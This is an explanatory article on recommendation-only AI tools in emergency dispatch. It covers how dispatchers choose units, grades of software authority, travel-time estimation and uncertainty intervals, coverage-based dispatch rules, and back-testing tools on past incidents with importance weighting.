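# Recommendation-only AI in emergency dispatch: testing on past incidents, dispatcher approval and fallback

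## What dispatchers do and what a recommendation-only tool changes

An emergency dispatcher works in a control room and decides which unit to send to each incident. A unit is any crewed vehicle the service can send, such as an ambulance, fire engine, police car or helicopter. The call-taker, who questions the caller, may be a different person, though in small control rooms one person often does both jobs.

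Software has supported dispatchers for decades. Newer tools suggest a unit or a route by learning from past incidents or searching through many possible assignments. Such a tool is recommendation-only if it displays advice but only a person can send, divert or hold back a unit.

### From the call to the arrival

Ramos, a Californian police chief, writes in *Governing AI in emergency communications* that the basic dispatch sequence has hardly changed since the 1980s: a human answers the call, enters the information, sets the priority and dispatches an officer. Ambulance calls are handled in much the same way.

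Suppose a woman calls because her father has chest pain and is sweating. The call-taker asks where she is and types the address into the computer-aided dispatch system (CAD), the control room's main software, which records incidents, tracks units and sends them orders. CAD converts the address into map coordinates. The call-taker then asks a set of questions, such as whether the father is awake and breathing normally, and the answers determine the incident type and priority, which CAD stores. In many control rooms, the dispatcher can see the incident before the call-taker has finished asking the questions.

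To choose a unit, the dispatcher needs to know what the service ought to send and which units are free. The response plan, a fixed table written in advance, lists which units go to each type and place of incident. For a fire in one square of the map, it might list station 2, then 4, then 1, then 3, an order chosen by people with local knowledge. Automatic vehicle location (AVL), the feed that reports each vehicle's position to the control room, shows where the units are. CAD also holds each unit's status, such as available, travelling, at the scene or at hospital. Crews mostly set this themselves by pressing a button, so a crew that forgets to press it can be free outside a hospital while the control room's screen shows it as busy.

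The dispatcher picks an ambulance, and CAD sends the order to the crew's data terminal, a screen in the vehicle. Many services also repeat the order by radio. The crew accept the job and set off, following the terminal's navigation or the driver's own knowledge. AVL updates their position as they travel.

The dispatcher can still change which units are assigned while the ambulance is on its way. If the daughter reports that her father has stopped breathing, the call-taker raises the priority, and the dispatcher may add a second crew or divert a closer one from a minor job. When the ambulance arrives, the crew press another button and CAD records the time. Response time runs from the emergency call to this arrival, while travel time covers only the drive. The crew's status changes again when they leave for hospital and when they are free for the next call. Anyone who later trains or tests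 a tool can use these timestamps.

### The suggestions that dispatchers already get

Dispatchers have long had advice from computers. A response plan in the computer-aided dispatch (CAD) system produces a list of units as soon as the call-taker enters the type and location of an incident. With automatic vehicle location (AVL), CAD can also list the nearest available units. Cruder versions measure distance in a straight line, which can favour an ambulance on the wrong side of a river, while better ones measure it along the roads. In both cases the dispatcher selects from the list.

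A learned tool adds estimates derived from past incidents. It might predict how long a particular drive takes at 17:40 on a wet Friday, or how soon a crew now at the hospital will be free. An optimising tool compares the consequences of different assignments, including for people who have not rung yet. Say ambulance A is six minutes from the father and is the only free unit in the north of the city, while ambulance B is seven minutes away in a district with three other free units. A nearest-unit rule selects A. An optimising tool may recommend B, because sending A would leave the north uncovered. Whether keeping the north covered justifies the extra minute depends on the patient, and for a cardiac arrest it probably doesn't.

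A dispatcher can check a nearest-unit suggestion by glancing at the map, but she can't use the map to check a claim that sending a different unit is better for the city over the next half hour. That claim depends on forecasts the map does not show. Her approval is still a real decision, though she has less to base it on unless the tool displays its reasons.

### Four grades of authority

People use "AI dispatch" for arrangements that give software very different amounts of power. Asking what happens if the dispatcher does nothing helps tell them apart.

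| Grade | What the software does with its choice | If the dispatcher does nothing | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Silent output | Records it and shows it to nobody in the control room | Dispatch goes on as if the tool were absent | A tool on trial logs the ambulance it would have picked for each live call |
| 2. Advice | Displays it and waits | No unit moves | CAD lists the nearest free ambulances and the dispatcher selects one |
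| 3. Default with a veto | Displays it and starts a countdown | The unit receives the order when the countdown ends | A system orders out the first fire engine on the response plan after ten seconds unless the dispatcher cancels |
| 4. Automatic dispatch | Sends the order itself | The unit receives the order at once | A system analyses a call and sends police officers within seconds |

The examples of silent output and of the veto are invented. The automatic example comes from *Smart dispatching*, a futures study by Jamison, a police lieutenant. He imagines software that sends officers to major incidents in seconds, while humans provide oversight and handle unusual cases, but says policing cannot yet do this. London's ambulance service had already tried to automate much of its allocation in 1992, with a system that failed within days of going live.

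Recommendation-only means advice, the second grade, so no order goes out until a dispatcher approves it. Under a default with a veto, a dispatcher can still stop a bad order, but it goes out unless someone acts in time. Suppose a dispatcher is on the radio to a crew at a fire when a new recommendation appears. If the tool only advises, the new incident waits until she turns to it. The delay may harm the caller, but no unit has gone to the wrong place. If the tool sends the order after a ten-second countdown, the order leaves before she has read the address. The busier the control room, the more orders go out unchecked, which gives the software more authority when dispatchers have the least time to supervise it.

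A veto window also makes the records less useful, because an investigator cannot tell whether the dispatcher agreed with an uncancelled order or never saw it. When the tool only recommends, someone has to act before any order goes out, although a click made out of habit proves little about judgement. A service might still decide that a veto window is worthwhile, for instance where the response plan leaves almost nothing to decide and seconds count. It would then need evidence about what happens when nobody intervenes, and it should not describe the tool as recommendation-only.

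A tool can also go beyond giving advice in a less obvious way, by removing an ambulance from the dispatcher's list instead of ranking it low and leaving it there. In practice, this comes close to withholding the ambulance.

A single product can also fall into different grades for different decisions. *New Orleans hoping limited AI use could speed response for emergencies* (Tyler, 2026) describes an AI agent that answers some 911 calls without anyone approving each answer. It answers only when all operators are busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that the control room already has on record. The agent asks whether the caller is ringing about that crash. It tells callers who say yes that they may hang up unless they were involved or have more to report, and returns all others to the queue for a human. The agent therefore acts automatically in a small part of call handling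 but has no authority over units.

### Need, unit and route

The call about the father involves three decisions that reports of "AI in dispatch" often run together.

The call-taker judges how ill the patient is from what the caller says. Software for this task processes call audio or typed notes, and it typically errs by missing a cardiac arrest or raising a false alarm. The task also includes ranking patients against each other when several are waiting.

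The choice of unit depends on vehicle positions, crew status, skills and equipment, and on what cover would remain for everyone else. A tool can assess the patient's condition correctly and still recommend an ambulance that left its post five minutes ago.

Which way should the crew drive? Here the relevant data are roads, closures and traffic, and the driver usually has the last word.

Good performance on one of these is not evidence of good performance on the others, and the published research mostly concerns the patient. Lee, Kim and Chang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, searched six databases for peer-reviewed studies from January 2021 to August 2026 and kept 18. Eleven dealt with recognising or classifying patients, including three on detecting cardiac arrest during the call. Two others used simulated calls and did not fit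 that category.

Only five of the review's 18 studies concerned dispatch support. Three of those were about priority: whether a traffic crash needs lights and sirens, which of several ambulance requests should come first, and which less urgent patients should go first when ambulances are short. The fourth predicted ambulance response times to help decide when a drone should carry a defibrillator to the patient, and the fifth optimised ambulance routes. As the review describes them, none of the 18 tested a tool that picks which ambulance to send.

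The drone study comes closest, since it concerns whether to send an extra vehicle. It estimated that its model could cut the median response time from 5.8 to 3.9 minutes with up to 30% fewer drone flights, but the estimate was based on past data. The route study reported 92.3% accuracy, but Lee and colleagues note that it was unclear what outcome this figure measured. That is a serious gap, because an "accurate" route could mean the one the driver took or the fastest one available.

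Ranking patients and choosing units sometimes overlap. If two patients are waiting and one ambulance is free, ranking the patients determines where the ambulance goes. But a tool that ranks patients well may still choose poorly between vehicles. The two randomised trials in the review, one on recognising cardiac arrest and one on ranking less urgent patients, therefore leave the quality of unit recommendations untested.

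Operations researchers have worked on ambulance allocation for decades but often don't call it AI. Lee and colleagues searched for terms such as "machine learning", so they may have missed some of this work. They also excluded conference proceedings and preprints, where computer scientists publish much of their work. The gap in research on unit choice is in the medical literature on AI, which is also where most of the trials on live calls come from.

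### Adoption in late 2026

Carey (2026), in *Survey*, reported that 42% of 911 emergency call centres were using, piloting or evaluating AI. The 740 emergency communications professionals surveyed wanted AI to start with routine work (call transcription, non-emergency calls and translation) and broadly agreed that it will never replace human public safety workers.

The survey's organisers appear to be APCO International, an association for public safety communications workers, and RapidSOS, a company that sells technology to 911 centres. SecurityInfoWatch's *Survey Finds Two-Thirds of 911 Centers Are Using or Exploring AI* (2026) names both. It appeared the same day and lists the same three priority uses, so it almost certainly describes the same survey. Its two-thirds figure presumably includes centres that are "exploring" AI but have not begun an evaluation. Even the 42% combines centres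 that rely on AI every day with centres still evaluating it, so the share in routine use must be lower, perhaps much lower.

Intrado (2026), another seller of 911 technology, states that nearly half of 911 professionals already use AI, but this figure counts people rather than centres. An earlier survey, reported in Built In's *What the Future of Human-AI Collaboration Looks Like for Emergency Response*, also gives a figure of 42%, but for the share of centres that were not yet using AI and were interested in doing so. Among centres that had adopted AI, one in four used it for live transcription, 19% used it for translation, and 10% were piloting automated call triage or virtual assistants.

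The named examples fit this pattern:

- Snohomish County, in Washington state, has an assistant called Ava that answers its non-emergency line and had handled more than 220,000 calls since 2024, according to KIRO 7's *Snohomish County using AI to help dispatchers with 911 calls*. The county is also helping to pilot a second tool, which gives call-takers notes and reference points during real emergencies.
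- Westcomm Regional Dispatch in Massachusetts planned a phased introduction of AI for non-emergency calls, with support for several languages, as Firehouse's *Massachusetts 9-1-1 Center to Begin Using AI for Non-Emergency Calls* (2026) records.
- Hamilton County in Tennessee uses keyword detection to alert supervisors to critical calls, an example that comes from CISA (2025), the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency.
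- Seattle's fire department analysed medical 911 calls with AI for more than two years without telling the public, according to EMS1's *Report finds Seattle 911 EMS calls monitored by AI without public disclosure* (2026).

All of these concern calls. US government publications describe AI more broadly as a "decision-support tool", a phrase used in both NTIA's *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence* (2024) and Holcomb's blog post for CISA, *SAFECOM and National Council of Statewide Interoperability Coordinators (NCSWIC) develop Artificial Intelligence*. But a reader who takes "decision support" to mean advice on which ambulance to send will overestimate how far the use of AI has progressed. A centre can use AI to transcribe every call and still choose every ambulance as it did before, so a 42% adoption figure is consistent with the judgement of Lee and colleagues that AI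 is still far from routine implementation in emergency medical practice.

It is hard to find a service whose own documents describe AI choosing units. The closest example is a press release from Mark43, a company that sells CAD to police and fire departments in Massachusetts. It advertises "AI-assisted recommendations" that reduce the workload of call-takers and dispatchers and guide new staff. This is a vendor's description of its own product, and it could cover anything from suggesting an incident code to suggesting a fire engine. Intrado also asserts that no AI system has the authority to dispatch resources without explicit human authorisation. This is better read as a company's position than as a finding about what every control room does, but it shows that at least one large supplier supports AI that advises and opposes AI that dispatches automatically or unless a human vetoes it.

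## How the tool chooses a unit and a route

When the call-taker enters an incident's type and address, the recommendation tool lists the units that are free and suitably equipped, estimates each one's travel time, scores the options, and shows them to the dispatcher with the best score on top. This can take less than a second. Most of the difficulty is in estimating travel times and scoring the options.

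### Listing the candidates

"Free" units include some that are already on the road. *Policies for the Operation of an Ambulance Fleet under Uncertainty* (Guigues, Kleywegt and Nascimento, 2026) explains that a service can send an ambulance that is returning to its station or heading to another emergency, though it typically doesn't redirect a crew that is busy with a patient. The dispatcher may also hold a less urgent call in a queue to keep the last few ambulances available, so sending nobody yet can be one of the options.

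Equipment is harder to handle, because the better-equipped ambulance may be farther away. Many services run basic ambulances alongside advanced ones, whose crews can give more drugs and intravenous treatment. If a basic ambulance is 10 minutes away and an advanced one 20, the better choice depends on the emergency. For a cardiac arrest, speed matters more than advanced skills. A tool can treat equipment as a filter, which removes the basic ambulance from the list, or as a penalty, which ranks it lower. The penalty is safer wherever the basic crew could do something useful.

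### Estimating the drive

The simplest methods estimate travel time by dividing distance by a fixed speed or looking up a stored time between two districts. More detailed methods split the road network into segments, estimate a time for each and add them up. *Travel time estimation for ambulances using Bayesian data augmentation* (2013) did this with GPS readings from moving ambulances, estimating both a typical time for each segment and how much that time varies. Some newer models don't use individual roads and instead learn from recorded trips to predict travel time from the origin, destination, priority, weekday and hour.

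An emergency service could also get travel-time estimates from ordinary navigation software such as Google Maps, but these are for a car that waits at red lights and in traffic. In many countries, an ambulance using its lights and sirens is allowed to pass queued traffic and go through red lights.

*Effect of urgency level on prehospital emergency transport times* (Valentin, Hansen and colleagues, 2023) compared estimated and actual travel times for 10,939 ambulance journeys from the scene to a hospital in Denmark. Each journey was matched with a Google estimate for the same weekday, time of day and kind of weather. For journeys under lights and sirens, Google's median time was 27% too long, and the estimate from the ambulances' own navigation system was 23% too long. For patients the service handled at the lower urgency throughout, the two estimates were too short, by 11% and 19% respectively,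 partly because crews started the navigation about 1.8 minutes before driving off. A single fixed percentage therefore can't correct the estimates at both urgency levels.

Local driving rules also affect how closely estimated travel times match an ambulance's. *Googling Service Boundaries for Endovascular Clot Retrieval (ECR) Hub Hospitals* reports that in Australia, where ambulance crews have to stop at traffic lights, Google's times differed from the ambulances' by only about 3.5 minutes.

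Two papers from Malmö University study the problem using trips from 2020 and 2021 in Skåne, a region in southern Sweden. One of them, *Beyond Heuristics and Commercial Navigation* (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), tested Google's estimates, a rule of thumb that ambulances are 5% faster than cars, and a neural network trained on the trips.

| Trip priority | Actual time as a share of Google's estimate | Google's mean error (minutes) | Mean error of the 5% rule (minutes) | Neural network's mean error (minutes) |
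|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 54% | 26.83 | 24.53 | 5.58 |
| Urgent | 70% | 19.50 | 18.59 | 4.55 |
| Routine | 87% | 10.11 | 9.75 | 4.78 |

The 5% rule barely helps, and the network looks far better than either alternative. But the comparison puts Google at a disadvantage. The researchers had only area names for each trip, so Google's estimates used approximate start and end points, while the network could learn from past trips how long travel between those areas usually took. Google also doesn't give estimates for past dates, so the researchers used estimates for future dates, and traffic may have changed since 2020.

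In Denmark, siren journeys took about 79% of the time Google estimated, compared with 54% in Skåne. But even routine trips in Skåne, presumably driven without sirens, were faster than Google's estimate, whereas ordinary Danish journeys were slower. Dividing the percentage for emergency trips by the percentage for routine trips gives about 62% in Skåne and about 70% in Denmark. The two studies therefore roughly agree on how much time urgent driving saves, and much of the remaining gap probably comes from how the Swedish study obtained its Google estimates.

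### Which trips the Swedish data contain

A tool that chooses units needs to predict how long the drive to the caller will take, but such drives probably don't make up most of the Skåne data. *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch*, the second Malmö paper (Abid, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026), reports that only 2,345 of the 20,738 trips left after cleaning were emergencies, while 14,421 were routine. Half of all trips took more than 31 minutes, and even the emergencies averaged about 30 minutes, which is long for a drive to an emergency caller.

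Other details also make it likely that many of the trips were transfers between hospitals. The data cleaning removed trips between healthcare facilities with the same map coordinates, and the paper refers to "ambulance transfers". It also reports that 16,096 of the trips ran on routes with more than 500 trips each, so at most 32 routes account for over three quarters of the data. Calls from people's homes would be unlikely to produce that pattern, even with locations recorded only by area. Neither paper states how many trips were runs to a caller.

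This limits how useful the accuracy figures are to a dispatcher. In the second paper, the network's average error was 4.42 minutes, or about 10% of the trip. The data don't show whether the 10% holds for shorter drives. If it did, the error on a six-minute drive would be about 36 seconds, which is a large part of the difference in travel time between two nearby ambulances.

*Modelling Metropolitan-area Ambulance Mobility under Blue Light Conditions* (2018) compared several ways of predicting ambulance drive times to incidents in London, and on average all of them predicted times that were too short. One method's most common error was about 130 seconds. Google's predicted times for siren journeys in Denmark were too long, so a service has to measure the error on its own drives before correcting it.

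### Adding a margin to the estimate

A travel-time estimate that is right on average can still rank two ambulances in the wrong order. In a Hong Kong simulation in *Selective Ambulance Dispatch Under Contextual Travel-Time Uncertainty* (Lin, Long and Nguyen, 2026), the ambulance predicted to be 90 seconds faster arrived 140 seconds later. The second Malmö paper therefore adds an interval to each prediction.

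In its example, ambulance A is estimated to arrive in 10 minutes, plus or minus 5, and ambulance B in 11, plus or minus 1. The service wants someone there within 12 minutes. A has the shorter estimate, but its interval runs from 5 to 15 minutes, well past the limit. B's runs from 10 to 12, so B is the safer choice. If each interval holds 90% of outcomes, spread evenly, and the other 10% is split equally between the two sides, A misses the limit roughly 32% of the time and B 5%.

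A may still be better for the patient. It is faster on average, and in a cardiac arrest the chance of survival falls steeply at first and then levels off, so arriving at 5 minutes may raise that chance more than arriving at 15 minutes lowers it. A tool that optimises for the 12-minute limit would recommend B, but one that optimises for survival could well recommend A.

The intervals come from a method called conformal prediction, which turns past errors into a margin:

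1. Set aside *n* recorded trips that the model did not learn from.
2. For each of these trips, compute the absolute difference between the predicted and the actual time.
3. Sort these errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, where *α* is the share of misses the service will tolerate. With 99 trips and *α* = 0.1, this is the 90th smallest error.
4. Add this margin to each new prediction and subtract it, which gives the two ends of the interval.

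The method guarantees that a new trip's actual time will fall inside the interval with a probability of at least 1 − *α*, if the new trip is exchangeable with the ones set aside. Exchangeable means that every ordering of the trips is equally likely. The new trip's error is then equally likely to take any rank among the 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the margin will then be wide.

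Exchangeability fails when conditions change, such as when a bridge closes or a new hospital opens. The tool itself might also make it fail by sending ambulances on drives that dispatchers used to avoid, since the recorded trips include few of those.

In Skåne, the margin for 90% coverage was 8.8 minutes, and 89.1% of the test trips fell inside their intervals. But the guarantee applies to the average over all trips. Coverage dropped to about 83% for the longest quarter of trips by distance, while the intervals for short trips were wider than necessary.

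A single margin also can't do what the example with A and B requires, because adding the same 8.8 minutes to both estimates never changes their order. Abid and colleagues also tried a separate margin for each priority level, but both ambulances would be driving to the same call and so would still get the same margin. Only their third version could distinguish between the two. It estimates a low and a high travel time for each trip, then adjusts these using past errors. Coverage stayed between 88.9% and 91.6% in all four distance groups, but the average interval was 20.8 minutes wide. Intervals that wide would nearly all overlap when most ambulances are within a few minutes of each other.

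### The nearest unit or cover for the next call

The simplest score is travel time, which ranks the nearest unit first. An optimising tool also considers how sending a unit could delay help for people who call later.

In the earlier example, ambulance A is 6 minutes from the patient and is the only free unit in the north of the city, while B is 7 minutes away in a well-covered district. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a call from the north while A is away, and that this caller would wait 6 minutes longer than if A had stayed. Sending A then adds 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 minutes of expected waiting for someone else, which brings its total to 7.2 minutes. The total for B is 7 minutes. If every minute counts equally, B is better by 12 seconds, but A would be better if the chance of another call were below one in six. The ranking depends on a demand forecast and on several travel times that could easily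 be off by more than 12 seconds, so the tool ought to present this as a near tie.

Now suppose the patient is in cardiac arrest. Lin and colleagues cite a model in which about 49% of patients survive with immediate resuscitation and 22% after a four-minute delay, a loss of nearly seven percentage points a minute. Suppose also that one in fifty of the next callers is in cardiac arrest. Sending B then delays help to a person in cardiac arrest by one minute for certain, while sending A delays it by 0.2 × 0.02 × 6 = 0.024 minutes on average. This favours A by about forty to one. The other 49 callers would also wait, but Guigues and colleagues note that for emergencies other than cardiac arrest, studies have often found no statistically significant link between response time and survival. Waiting may still harm those callers, but it would have to do a lot of harm to make B the better choice.

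Tools therefore need to know how much a minute matters for each kind of patient, whether from the incident's priority or from a patient risk score. An older rule, which Andersson and Värbrand proposed in 2007, deals with this bluntly. It always sends the nearest ambulance to top-priority calls and considers cover only for the rest. For those, it computes each zone's "preparedness":

preparedness = (1/*λ*) × the sum of *γ*/*t* over the ambulances that contribute most to the zone

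Here *t* is an ambulance's travel time to the zone, *γ* is a weight that is smaller for ambulances further down the queue to respond, and *λ* is the zone's expected demand. Among the ambulances that can arrive within a time limit, the rule sends the one whose departure leaves the least-prepared zone as well prepared as possible. A later test showed that this rule could perform worse than always sending the nearest ambulance.

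Another rule from the same literature shows why protecting cover can backfire. Suppose each ambulance is busy 40% of the time. If only one ambulance can reach a district, it is available for 60% of the district's calls. A fourth ambulance matters only when the other three are busy and it is free, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 3.8% of the time. A district therefore loses much less cover when its fourth ambulance is sent elsewhere than when its only one is. The rule considers all ambulances that can reach the patient within the time limit and sends the one whose absence least reduces cover in other districts, regardless of how much sooner another would arrive. In simulations, it produced far fewer late arrivals than sending the nearest ambulance but a much longer mean response time, which a service would overlook if it reported only the share of calls reached on time.

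Guigues and colleagues propose a measure that estimates how often each station would run out of ambulances, given how frequently calls come in and how long jobs last. In most of their tests on data from a large city, it beat nine earlier methods. They caution that the numbers are examples and not guidelines for dispatching, because nobody has an accurate model of how response time affects the patient for most types of emergency.

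### Dispatch as a sequence of decisions

The worked example looked one call ahead, but sending B now changes which ambulance is free for the next call, and therefore which can go to the one after that. Researchers model this as a sequential decision problem, in which each choice has an immediate consequence and also changes the situation for the next choice.

Mukhopadhyay, Pettet and colleagues (2019) built an early version for Nashville, described in *An Online Decision-Theoretic Pipeline for Responder Dispatch*. They used a semi-Markov decision process, a standard model for decisions that come at irregular intervals. Its state includes the waiting incidents, the position and status of every responder, and conditions such as traffic. The possible actions are to send a responder to an incident or back to its depot. The model also includes probabilities for what happens next and a quantity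 to minimize, which is response time, with future response times counting for less.

Earlier methods took weeks to work out the best action for every possible state, and had to start again if a vehicle broke down. The Nashville pipeline works out an action only for the current situation. It generates ten possible sequences of future incidents from patterns in past ones. For each unit that could respond almost as fast as the nearest (in most of the experiments, within 1.5 times its response time), it simulates these sequences and adds up the costs. It recommends the unit with the lowest average cost.

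With all 26 of Nashville's stations in use, this method changed the response time for 5 of 1,386 traffic accidents compared with sending the nearest unit. Responders reached those five an average of 39 seconds sooner, a saving of about a seventh of a second per accident across the whole set. With only three stations, the method changed the response time for 150 accidents, with an average saving of 35 seconds. Nashville's responders also attend other emergencies, which the test left out, so the real system is under more strain than the 26-station result implies. But the result suggests that where units are plentiful, the nearest one is nearly always the right choice. Some incidents can also wait longer under this method. In the test with 13 stations, one waited more than 200 seconds longer than it would have under the nearest-unit rule, and the model had no information about how severe it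 was.

*Optimization-Augmented Machine Learning for Vehicle Operations in Emergency Medical Services* (Rautenstrauß and Schiffer, 2025) uses past days, when every call is known, to compute which ambulance should have gone where. A neural network then learns to score possible assignments so that a second optimiser, working without information about future calls, produces similar assignments. In a simulation with San Francisco's emergency calls, this cut the mean response time by up to 30% compared with sending the nearest ambulance and using a simple rule to return it to a station.

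The 30% improvement comes from the scenarios with 50 ambulances. With 25, the best networks gained between 2% and 13%. This seems to conflict with the Nashville study, where planning ahead affected more incidents when units were scarce. The likely reason is that the San Francisco system also decides where each ambulance should wait after finishing a job, and with more ambulances idle, it has more useful ways to position them. The paper credits much of the improvement to this repositioning, so a tool that only recommends a unit for each new call can't be expected to achieve the same gain. The simulation also assumed that ambulances travel in straight lines at 30 km/h and leave the moment they receive a call.

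A sequential model makes assumptions about later choices to value the current one, but if the tool only recommends, dispatchers may choose differently. Rautenstrauß and Schiffer found that with 25 ambulances, the network did better when its training included situations that followed from poor decisions. A service could similarly train its tool on situations that follow overrides. Overrides needn't be poor decisions, but they lead to situations that the tool's own plan would have avoided.

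### Route advice and the crew's choice

A tool that estimates travel time by adding up the times for road segments has to find a route for each unit before it can rank the units. It treats the road network as a graph, with junctions as points and roads as links, and searches for the path with the shortest total time. The Nashville pipeline predicted traffic speed on each road and then ran this search, which took about 0.2 seconds per route.

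When a bridge closes, the tool removes that link from its road graph and searches for a way round. If the detour turns ambulance A's 6-minute drive into 14 minutes, ambulance B should move to the top of the list. If the tool updates the crew's navigation but not the ranking, it will still recommend A. A fire engine needs a different version of the graph from a police car, without the low bridges, weak bridges and tight turns it can't manage.

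The crew can still take a different route from the one the tool recommends. *Driving the ambulance*, a research review, describes navigation as support for the driver, who has to find the fastest route, not necessarily the shortest, and one that suits the road and the weather. Drivers can see a blocked lane that isn't in any database yet, and they may know that the back entrance of an estate is quicker.

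The routes crews choose affect the tool's accuracy. *Modelling Metropolitan-area Ambulance Mobility under Blue Light Conditions* found that estimates for drives of more than eight minutes were good when based on the route the crew had actually taken, but diverged when based on the predicted route. So some of the apparent error in predicted speed comes from predicting the wrong route. A service that wants to improve its estimates should record the suggested and driven routes separately. It shouldn't count a different route as an override, because the dispatcher's decision about the unit still stands.

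### Recommendations from language models

Some researchers now use language models to recommend a response. *DispatchRAG* (Adhipradhana, Javanmardi and colleagues, July 2026) presents a system that analyzes dashcam footage of a crash. One model describes what is visible in 16 frames. The system then looks up relevant passages in a small collection of Japanese traffic laws and emergency protocols, and a second model uses the description and the passages to recommend which services to send, citing a rule for each.

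The team tested it on 500 clips they had labelled by hand, 320 that needed an ambulance and 180 that didn't. To compare, they also gave three other models the frames and the same rules and asked each for the whole plan in a single step. The last row of the table is a simple calculation, included for comparison.

| System | Ambulances sent unnecessarily (of 180) | Ambulances missed (of 320) |
|---|---|---|
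| DispatchRAG | 58 | 62 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 115 | 25 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 146 | 9 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 175 | 4 |
| Always send an ambulance | 180 | 0 |

Adhipradhana and colleagues' system, DispatchRAG, has the highest accuracy, 76%, and they call it the safest and best balanced because the others send an ambulance to almost everything. Accuracy treats a missed ambulance and an unnecessary one as equally bad, though few dispatchers would. Compared with always sending an ambulance, DispatchRAG avoids 122 unnecessary trips but misses 62 people who need an ambulance. If a miss is more than twice as bad as an unnecessary trip, the service would do better to ignore the video and send an ambulance every time.

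The comparison models still made serious errors. On a clip of a minor bump between a car and a truck, one reported a pedestrian who wasn't there and another falsely reported an overturned truck. A busy service can't make many unnecessary ambulance trips, and dispatchers will stop paying attention to the tool if they learn that it always recommends an ambulance. All three models are also small or older, so the table is weak evidence of how newer ones would perform.

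Unlike the tools above, DispatchRAG recommends only what kinds of unit a crash needs. It has no vehicle positions, so it can't select which ambulance to send. Its output could provide the list of suitable units, which is the first step, but another system would have to do the rest.

### Information the tool lacks

Every step depends on the data the computer has received. The neural networks in the Malmö papers use no live traffic or weather data, and Abid and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't account for a major road closure or several serious incidents at once. Times for trips on the same route at the same hour had a median standard deviation of about 7 minutes, and no model can explain that variation without more information. Position data can also be out of date.

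Some relevant facts rarely become data. A crew might have just told the dispatcher over the radio that they need ten minutes after a child's death. The caller may live on the 20th floor of a building with a broken lift, so the ambulance arrives on time but the crew reach the patient much later. A dispatcher who has worked in the town for years may know that the road past the stadium will be full of people in 15 minutes because a match is about to end.

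## Testing the tool on past incidents

Before any dispatcher sees a tool's recommendations, the service can back-test it on past incidents. The tool receives only the data that the control room had at the time, and testers compare its choices with what the dispatchers did and what followed. Back-testing is inexpensive, puts no caller at risk and can cover several years of calls. However, the records contain a response time only for the unit that was sent. If the tool would have recommended a different unit, someone has to estimate when that unit would have arrived, and these estimates tend to make the tool look better than it is.

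### Rebuilding the moment of the decision

Suppose the call about the father with chest pain came in last March, and the dispatcher chose an ambulance at 14:32:10. Testing the tool on that decision takes four steps:

1. Rebuild what the control room's systems held at that second: the last position and status that each unit had reported, the other open incidents, the known road closures, and the address, type and priority of the new call.
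2. Hide everything that arrived later, such as the crew's diagnosis or the time the ambulance got there.
3. Run the tool, and save its full ranking and the travel times it estimated.
4. Compare its top choice with the ambulance the dispatcher sent, and with the result where the records contain one.

The rebuilt data have to include the faults in the real data. If an ambulance had last reported its position four minutes earlier, the tool should get that old position, even though the testers can now work out where the vehicle was.

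Hiding later information is difficult because many databases keep only the latest value of a field. If the father stopped breathing at 14:35 and the call-taker raised the priority, the record may show the higher priority as though it had applied from the start. A tool tested on that record will seem to have predicted the cardiac arrest. Staff may also correct an address or fill in a crew's missing button press hours afterwards. The safest approach is to rebuild each field from a log of timestamped changes and to leave out any field that has no such log.

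Wang, Ng and colleagues (2023), in *Building a Machine Learning-based Ambulance Dispatch Triage Model for Emergency Medical Services*, trained a model on 361,506 emergency cases in Singapore to judge their urgency. The model ranks patients rather than choosing units, but the testing problems are the same. When a call-taker had asked a question more than once, the researchers kept the latest answer, so the model received "unconscious" for a patient who lost consciousness during the call. Call-takers there have one minute to decide, so some of those answers may have come too late to inform their decision.

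The testers should also split the records by date, training the tool on earlier incidents and testing it on later ones. A random split puts incidents from the same afternoon in both sets. If a burst water main slowed every drive through the city centre one Tuesday, a model trained on half of that day's drives will predict the other half well, but it won't have that help in live use. Wang and colleagues used ten random splits, each with 80% of the calls for training and 20% for testing. Their calls ran from January 2018 to August 2020, so the model they tested on calls from the first months of the pandemic had already learned from other calls in the same weeks, which a model built in December 2019 could not have done.

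### The response time nobody recorded

Suppose the tool and the dispatchers chose the same ambulance in 850 of 1,000 past incidents. The recorded response times for those 850 apply to both, so they can't show which chooses better. The comparison depends on the other 150, where the log contains the response time for the dispatcher's choice but not for the tool's. *contextual* (2018), which documents a software package for testing decision rules, describes such logs as partial feedback, since they contain outcomes only for actions that some other rule chose.

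Scoring the tool by how often it agrees with the dispatchers measures imitation rather than the quality of its recommendations. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that Nashville's system sent the available responder closest in a straight line. A tool that copied this rule would match the log every time, even when the rule made a bad choice, and a tool that avoided those bad choices would score lower. Disagreements also differ in how much they matter. A tool that departs from the dispatchers in 20% of incidents, by a few seconds each, is safer than one that departs in 2% and recommends a crew without the right equipment.

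Measuring how often the tool agrees with experienced dispatchers helps testers find faults in their own work. If the two agree in only 30% of incidents, the testers have probably reconstructed the unit statuses incorrectly.

### Weighting the incidents that match

If past dispatchers sometimes sent one ambulance and sometimes another in the same situation, the occasions that match the tool's choice can stand in for the rest. Statisticians call this importance weighting:

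estimated mean response time = (1/*N*) × the sum over all incidents of (*q*/*p*) × *y*

Here *N* is the number of incidents, *y* is the recorded response time, *p* is the probability that past dispatchers would send the unit they did in that situation, and *q* is the probability that the tool would recommend the same unit. If the tool always gives the same answer in the same situation, *q* is 1 when its answer matches the log and 0 when it doesn't. Incidents that don't match therefore drop out, and each matching incident is weighted by 1/*p*.

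Suppose that in 100 similar incidents the dispatchers chose at random, sending ambulance A 80 times and ambulance B 20 times, and that the tool would always send B. B had a one-in-five chance of being sent, so each of its 20 drives counts five times, and together they represent all 100 incidents. If B's drives took 7 minutes on average, the estimated average drive time for the tool is 7 minutes.

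In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) call this method the gold standard for data in which chance determined the past choices. It needs no model of how long B would have taken, but it doesn't work if the past choices followed a fixed rule. If the response plan put A first and the dispatchers always sent A, then *p* is zero for B, and the log contains no drive by B to count, however many years it covers.

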